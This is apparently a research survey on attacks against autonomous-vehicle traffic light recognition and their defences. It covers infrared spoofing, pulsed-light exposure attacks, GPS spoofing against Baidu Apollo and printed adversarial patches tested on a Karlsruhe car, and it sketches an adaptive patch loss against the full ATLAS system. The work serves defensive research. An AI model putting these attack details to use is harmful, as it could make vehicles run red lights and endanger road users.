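Cameras without an infrared filter usually record invisible near-infrared light as magenta, which is close enough to red to be mistaken for it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, put infrared lamps into a small model of a traffic light. A Tesla Model 3 displayed it as a red light and, when the lamps were brighter, also displayed a stop line. The driver saw only an unlit signal. This attack creates a false red, so the main danger is an unexpected stop. Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed that infrared light can also produce a false green.

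An infrared filter in the camera blocks this light before it reaches the sensor. Wang and colleagues consider this the easiest and most robust defence but did not test it. They object that a filter would cost $100 to $150 per camera, or $600 to $900 for a car with six. They also warn that a filter would reduce the light available at night and make colours inaccurate.

The warning about colour is doubtful. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, explain that ordinary cameras include these filters to reproduce colours accurately, and that some automated cars leave them out to detect more in the dark. Bhupathiraju and colleagues observed that green traffic lights look blue to a camera without one. A filter might therefore improve the reading of traffic lights even without an attack. Its wide use in ordinary cameras also suggests that a car maker would pay much less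 than Wang and colleagues estimate.

The loss of night vision is a more serious objection. Zimmer and colleagues add that infrared light helps cameras find lane markings. A car could use a filtered camera for traffic lights and an unfiltered one for other tasks. Zimmer and colleagues tried putting infrared-absorbing film on a traffic sign instead, but the film made the sign much harder to recognise in daylight.

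In the newest work on filters, *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a spinning infrared display in front of traffic signs to make classifiers misread them. They evaluated filters and a software detector as defences. The infrared attack requires a camera without a filter, but they also built a visible-light version. An attacker facing a filtered camera could switch to visible light, though people might notice it.

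Wang and colleagues tested a software defence that looks for the reflection of a red light on nearby surfaces, preferably the road, on the principle that these surfaces reflect visible red light and absorb most infrared light. If the reflection is missing, the software raises an alarm. The complete detector scored 0.82, meaning that it would rank a randomly chosen infrared source as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine light 82% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5.

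Wang and colleagues consider this enough to alert a driver, but it is too weak to decide whether a car should ignore a red light. In daylight, a genuine signal may leave no visible reflection on the road. An attacker could also add a little visible red light to create the missing reflection, and Wang and colleagues did not test the detector against that.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

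Many cameras take a short, a medium and a long exposure and merge them into one picture. The short exposure preserves detail in bright areas, such as a lit lamp, and the long one captures the dark surroundings. This method assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this assumption with a pulsed light that reached some exposures more than others. On one phone, half the frames were at least 80% less bright than frames taken under a steady light of the same measured strength.

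The researchers also tested a driver-assistance camera in a parked car. A traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter and were surrounded by glare. Simulations showed strong effects at night and changes of less than about 8% in daylight. None of the tests included a traffic light, and the attack degrades the picture without producing a specific colour.

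The defence compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference and leaves out any that differs too much. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the brightness of the merged picture fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. The unoptimised program took 109 milliseconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres.

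The simulation corrupted only the long exposure, and the defence can reject only one exposure. An attacker who affected two exposures, or kept each change below the threshold, might get past it. If the reference came from recent frames, increasing the light gradually might also get past the defence. Domeke and colleagues suggest slightly varying the timing of the exposures at random, similar to using a random starting row, but did not test this.

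For traffic lights, the short exposure probably matters most, because a long one can make a lamp look white. A pulse is less likely to coincide with the short exposure, but if it did, rejecting that exposure could also remove the best record of the lamp's colour.

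## Whole driving systems under attack, in Baidu Apollo and a Karlsruhe test vehicle

On the road, a traffic light recogniser works alongside a map, an estimate of the car's position, often several cameras, and software that compares readings over time. Any of these might correct a network that an attacker has fooled. In a 2025 road test in Karlsruhe, these components stopped many attacks with printed patches, but the car still drove on at a red light when the junction had only one signal. An attacker can also target the components, for example by falsifying the car's position so that the recogniser reads the wrong light.

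### Gradient attacks on Apollo

In *SITAR*, Yang and Yang (2024) attacked Apollo's detector and classifier together. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, they used projected gradient descent to change pixels anywhere in each of 400 selected Apollo images. An attack counted as a success if the detector missed the light, the detected box did not overlap the real light, or the classifier gave the wrong colour.

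A lost light is less dangerous than a red light reported as green, but both count equally towards the success rate. An attack that hid 90% of the lights and never changed a colour would have a 90% success rate. Pavlitska and colleagues give no success rate for any of the three outcomes and mention no defence.

Yang and Yang rebuilt Apollo's recogniser in PyTorch, a neural network library, to run the attack, and released it as *TLR replicate*. The program takes one image and the light positions projected from the map, and returns the detected boxes, the colour scores and the match between each box and a mapped light. Testers can therefore attack both networks at once, as an adaptive attack should. But the program takes the map projections as given, so it can't reveal errors in the car's position, and its example does not include Apollo's correction of colours over time.

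Three student projects at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also attacked Apollo's traffic light model. In *FGSM attacks on traffic light recognition of the apollo autonomous driving system* (2021), the model mostly resisted the fast gradient sign method in normal conditions, but in bright and rainy scenes, almost invisible changes fooled it and got past all of Apollo's safeguards. *Universal adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle* (2021) used one pattern for many images and found that the model failed outside daylight conditions.

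Cheong (2023), in *Adversarial example construction against autonomous vehicle (part 2)*, found instead that rain, fog and time of day generally made little difference. The attack succeeded at budgets of 0.15 to 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about five to eight times the usual 8/255, so the changes would be easy to see. Cheong agrees with the first project that Apollo's safeguards were generally ineffective. This is consistent with Apollo's documentation, in which the software passes on every confident red or green reading unchanged.

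### Making Apollo look at the wrong light

An attacker can cause a red-to-green error by giving the car a false position, without fooling either network. Apollo uses the car's estimated position to predict where the next light will appear in the image, and searches only around that point. Tang, Shen and Chen (2021), in *Fooling Perception via Location*, moved this search region in a simulator by using a program to alter the GPS data. On the road, the attacker would follow the car and broadcast fake satellite signals.

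The simulated road had two junctions in a row, with a red light at the first and a green light at the second. For example, if both lights were 4 metres to the right of the camera's line of travel, 26 and 80 metres ahead, they would appear 8.7 and 2.9 degrees to the right of the image centre. If the car's estimated position were 3 metres too far right, the nearer light's predicted position would be at 2.2 degrees. A search region reaching 4.8 degrees to each side of that angle would contain the distant green light but not the nearby red one. With an error of 5 metres, the region would contain neither.

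Tang and colleagues ran Apollo 5.0 five times at each setting. When they introduced a 3-metre error 26 metres before the light, the car ran the red light every time (Wilson interval 57% to 100%). Errors of 3 to 4.5 metres worked in at least 80% of runs. With an error of 2 metres or less, the red light stayed in the search region. With an error of more than 4.5 metres, the car detected no light and stopped.

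Timing also mattered, because at 22 metres the car had already decided to stop. If the attack began more than 28 metres away, the car could leave the road before the junction, because it kept steering to correct its false position. Making the car stop at a green light was easier, since the attacker only had to move the search region away from all the lights. A 5-metre error did this in every run.

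Adversarial training, image filters and camera changes would not help against this attack, because the image is genuine and the distant light really is green. Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controls the car's estimated position, which is realistic only if the car relies on GPS alone. Most highly automated cars combine GPS with lidar and other sensors. Earlier research had shifted such a combined estimate by as much as 10 metres, but Tang and colleagues did not try the traffic light attack on a car that combines sensors. They call for more robust search regions but do not propose a specific design.

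Shen, one of the three, later presented LD3, a defence against false position estimates, in *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2022). LD3 compares the car's estimated sideways position with the lane lines its camera detects and stops the car when the two disagree. Shen tested it in a simulator, on a car-sized test chassis and against adaptive attacks. These tests concern the car's path, not its reading of traffic lights.

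Lane lines repeat across a road, so a check that only measured the car's position within a lane could miss a sudden jump of one whole lane. A lane is often about 3.5 metres wide, which is within the range of position errors that worked against Apollo. Comparing each new position with the car's recent movement should reveal such a jump.

### Designing a patch to go under a traffic light

Pavlitska and colleagues used a simpler tool, a printed poster placed under the traffic light. Their attacker has full access to the detector while designing the poster and afterwards only has to hang it up. They concentrated on changing the colour the detector reports and ignored attacks that only hide a light, because a map can reveal that a light is missing.

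The design process pastes the patch under every traffic light in the training images, at two to three times the width of the light. It then adjusts the patch to make this quantity small:

L = α·L_class + β·L_box + γ·L_smooth + δ·L_green

L_class is low when the detector reports the red light as green, and L_box is low when it still draws the box around the real light. L_smooth penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. L_green penalises green areas in the patch, because the detector might report them as an extra traffic light. The process takes ten gradient steps for each light and changes the same patch throughout, so the finished pattern has to work on many lights.

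Pavlitska and colleagues tested the patches on two versions of YOLO, v7 and v8, which they had trained for their earlier study, *TLD-READY*. Both detectors name the colour in the same step as they find the light. The tests used four collections of road images:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Average light, in pixels | Lights per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 4 | 5,093 | 8,334 | 11 × 23 | 1.85 |
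| LISA | 7 | 12,775 | 3,348 | 35 × 56 | 2.96 |
| HDTLR | 16 | 4,188 | 1,098 | 20 × 55 | 2.15 |
| DriveU | 20 | 28,525 | 12,453 | 16 × 51 | 7.02 |

The larger class counts include arrows and other symbols. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* also labels whether a light applies to the car and gives each physical light an ID that links its appearances. Researchers could use those IDs to test defences that combine readings of one light over time.

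Pavlitska and colleagues report strong attacks on all four datasets, but they give example images rather than success rates. The Bosch images were the easiest to attack, perhaps because they have the fewest classes. On LISA and HDTLR, the patches sometimes hid the real light or made the detector report a false one on the patch. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. In images with several lights, the attack worked better on the larger ones, which had larger patches. For an average Bosch light, the patch is only 22 to 33 pixels wide.

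One patch designed to make the detector read red arrows as green also made it misread other kinds of green arrow, probably because the symbols look similar.

### Printing the patch

The team next printed patches and placed them under a mobile traffic light of the kind used at roadworks. To choose a detector and design the patch, they took 388 pictures of the light, half red and half green. The best detector, a YOLOv7 trained on the Bosch images, had an average precision of 0.996 out of 1 without an attack. Another detector trained on the same images scored 0.23 for red lights.

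To prepare the patch for the road, Pavlitska and colleagues randomly rotated it while designing it, varied its brightness between 0.4 and 1.6 times the original, and moved it by a few pixels. They then photographed the light from 2 to 10 metres away with patches of three sizes. The smallest, 45 centimetres square, failed to suppress the red reading as the distance grew. The 60 and 75 centimetre versions worked about equally well at all the distances tried.

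A patch designed with the box term L_box changed red to green in digital images, but in print it made the red light disappear from the detector's output without producing a green one. A patch designed without that term had an area near its top that the detector associated strongly with green, so the false green reading may have come from the poster itself, with the real light above it suppressed. The location matters because a car with a map can compare the position of each detection with the known position of the light.

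The mobile light looked much larger in the photographs than the lights in the training data, and even without a patch the undefended detector found it reliably only from beyond 6 metres. Results at shorter distances are therefore hard to attribute to the patch alone.

### What ATLAS filtered out

For the road test, Pavlitska and colleagues used an automated Audi Q5 on a closed test site at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The car ran ATLAS, which Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*. ATLAS matches the detected lights to a map and combines the readings into a driving decision. One detector processes images from a medium-range camera, and a second alternates between images from a wide-angle and a telephoto camera.

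Each patch was designed for the detector, a YOLOv8 trained on DriveU, using pictures of three lights at the test site. The table lists how ATLAS responded to the patches' effects.

| Effect of the patch on the detector | Response of ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Reports a false extra light | Discards it |
| Loses the real light | Sets the state to "unknown" |
| Misreads one of several lights for the same lane | Chooses the correct manoeuvre |
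| Attack on the only light, under a clear sky | Loses a little confidence but keeps the correct colour |
| Attack on the only light, under an overcast sky | Sometimes reports green |

The first two responses are possible because the map records where a light should be. The third depends on a second signal, which many junctions have. This second signal is probably the most useful protection here, since it shows the current colour, which the map does not record. Pavlitska and colleagues do not explain how ATLAS chose between the conflicting readings. If it used the more confident one, a stronger patch could reverse the result. A rule that stops the car if either reading is red would be safer.

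Comparing readings over time also made the attack harder, because the patch had to produce the same wrong colour in many frames. Storing past readings can help more with signs, which don't change from one moment to the next. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on commercial sign recognisers and found them far less successful than research papers had suggested, partly because those systems store a sign's type and location.

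### Where the protection failed

At junctions with one light, the patches made ATLAS report a red light as green at medium distances, so the car kept its speed. At less than 7 metres, ATLAS sometimes recovered the correct colour and then lost it again, so the car alternated between holding its speed and braking fully. At less than 2 metres, ATLAS always read red correctly, but the car could no longer stop before the line and came to rest inside the junction.

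Recovery at 2 metres is too late because a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 7 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If it starts braking 2 metres before the light, it stops about 5 metres past it. It can stop within 2 metres only from 16 km/h or less. The stop line is usually before the signal, which leaves even less room.

The map may have helped less at longer distances because ATLAS accepts small differences between the detected and mapped positions of a light. A green light detected half a metre below the real one would appear about 4 degrees away from it at 7 metres, but only 1.4 degrees away at 20 metres. If the tolerance is a fixed number of pixels, ATLAS could reject the false position when the car is near and accept it when the car is farther away. In the road test, patches designed to keep the detector's box on the real light did not work. The successful patches lacked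 that constraint and looked more like traffic lights themselves.

Pavlitska and colleagues do not confirm this explanation. If it is right, a tighter tolerance would help but would also make ATLAS reject more genuine lights when the car's estimated position is slightly wrong. Setting the tolerance in metres at the light's known distance would be better than using a fixed number of pixels.

Rapid alternation between red and green is a warning sign, because a real signal does not change back and forth several times within a second or two. Treating this alternation as red would have prevented the cycles of braking and driving on at close range, but not the steady false green farther away.

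The road results are mostly qualitative. Pavlitska and colleagues do not report the number of runs, the car's speed or the share of runs that ended in a red-light violation. They describe the false greens at medium distances as reliable but call the colour changes in overcast weather inconsistent. They say the car was 1 to 7 metres from the light during the evaluation, which conflicts with their account of errors beyond 7 metres. The test shows that a printed patch can make a complete system run a red light, but not how often this would happen.

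### An attack designed for all of ATLAS

The patches were adaptive to the detector but not to the rest of ATLAS. An attacker who knew the whole system would design the patch on video of the car's approach, using both detectors and the map check. With m as the detector's score for green minus its highest score for another colour, measured on the box that ATLAS matches to the mapped light, a suitable loss to maximise is

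L = Σₜ Σ꜀ min( mₜ꜀, κ )

where t counts the frames and c the camera streams, and the cap κ works as in the earlier example of voting over five frames. Matching a box to the map is a yes-or-no step without a useful gradient, so the attacker would replace it with a gradual penalty for distance and then check each candidate patch on the real software.

A second detector may add little protection against such an attack. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. On a standard collection of photographs, SSD's mean average precision was 56.9% with a plain grey patch and 32.1% with the adversarial one. A patch made with an older method, against YOLOv5 alone, lowered it only to 40.1%. These patches lay on top of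 the objects and mainly made the detectors miss them. Making a detector misread a light's colour with a patch placed below the light is probably harder. However, the two detectors in ATLAS are both versions of YOLO and may share more weaknesses than the three in this experiment.

The attacker could also put a patch under every light. Pavlitska and colleagues did this in their digital tests, using the same pattern for all the lights. On the road, they found that attacking one of several lights was ineffective, but they report no test with patches under all of them. A second signal therefore means the attack takes more work and is easier to notice, but it rules the attack out only if it hangs where nobody can attach a poster.

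Even a better patch would face some limits. Pavlitska and colleagues consider patches larger than 80 centimetres square unrealistic, and the bright sky made their patches fail for reasons they do not explain. Only an attack on the complete system could show how much of the protection comes from these physical limits and how much from the software.

### Covering the patch

One of the two main approaches to defending specifically against patches is to look for an area that seems unnatural or has too much influence on the network's output, then cover it or paint over it (inpainting) before the image reaches the network. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses inpainting against patches of light projected onto signs. An adaptive attacker would try to design a patch that the search misses.

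The certified approach, which Saxena and colleagues tested on German signs, avoids that search by trying masks in every relevant position. Neither approach appears to have been tested on traffic lights in published work. The closest evidence comes from Metzen and colleagues, who preserved most of a detector's precision on the Bosch images by training it with patches.

A poster under a traffic light should be easier to mask in the camera image than a sticker on a sign, because masking it doesn't hide the lamp. A car with a map could blank out everything outside the signal's housing before reading the colour, as long as its position estimate was accurate enough.

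Apollo already does something similar, since its classifier receives only the part of the image inside the detected box. A patch below that box cannot directly affect the colour classification. It could still make the detector move the box onto the patch, and a patch that resembles a green light might then fool the classifier. Nobody appears to have tested printed patches on a system with separate networks for detection and colour, so it is unclear how much this separation helps.

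### Driving models without a separate recogniser

Some newer systems have no separate traffic light recogniser to protect. Instead, an end-to-end driving model takes in camera images and other sensor data and directly outputs a path or steering, throttle and brake commands. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The attacks blurred the images, inserted false objects or added coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference. Driving scores fell by up to 99%, even though the other sensors worked normally. Attacking only some of the frames still caused severe failures.

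The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty for running a red light is 0.7. A model that finishes the route but runs two red lights scores 49, while one that stops safely after 1% of the route scores 1. A 99% fall can therefore mean that the car barely moved, and the score alone isn't enough to tell how often it ran a red light. The tests used only one route, which was 1,130 metres long.

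Sahu and colleagues propose a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three cameras with overlapping views, or between two successive frames. It labels the input as normal or as one of the three attacks. They report that it detected these attacks better than earlier methods and with less computation. But the attacker in their tests does not know about the detector. A poster under a traffic light would be difficult to detect even if the attacker did not adapt to the detector, because it is a real object that looks consistent from every camera and in every frame.

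Simple filtering has worked poorly in these models. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked planners in which one network scores possible paths and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Three kinds of input preprocessing left the attack success rate at 100% for every planner tested. One planner's driving score fell by about 74% without a defence and by 65% to 73% with one. The paper suggests training the scoring network to separate good and bad paths more clearly, or adding a fixed check of the path's geometry. A geometry check could reject a path that leaves the road, but it could not detect a red light.

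Other recent tests cover different tasks. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests adversarial training and other defences with YOLO and OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on road signs and the distance to the vehicle ahead. *NutVLM* (2026) proposes a defence for driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare how often an end-to-end model under attack runs red lights with and without a defence.
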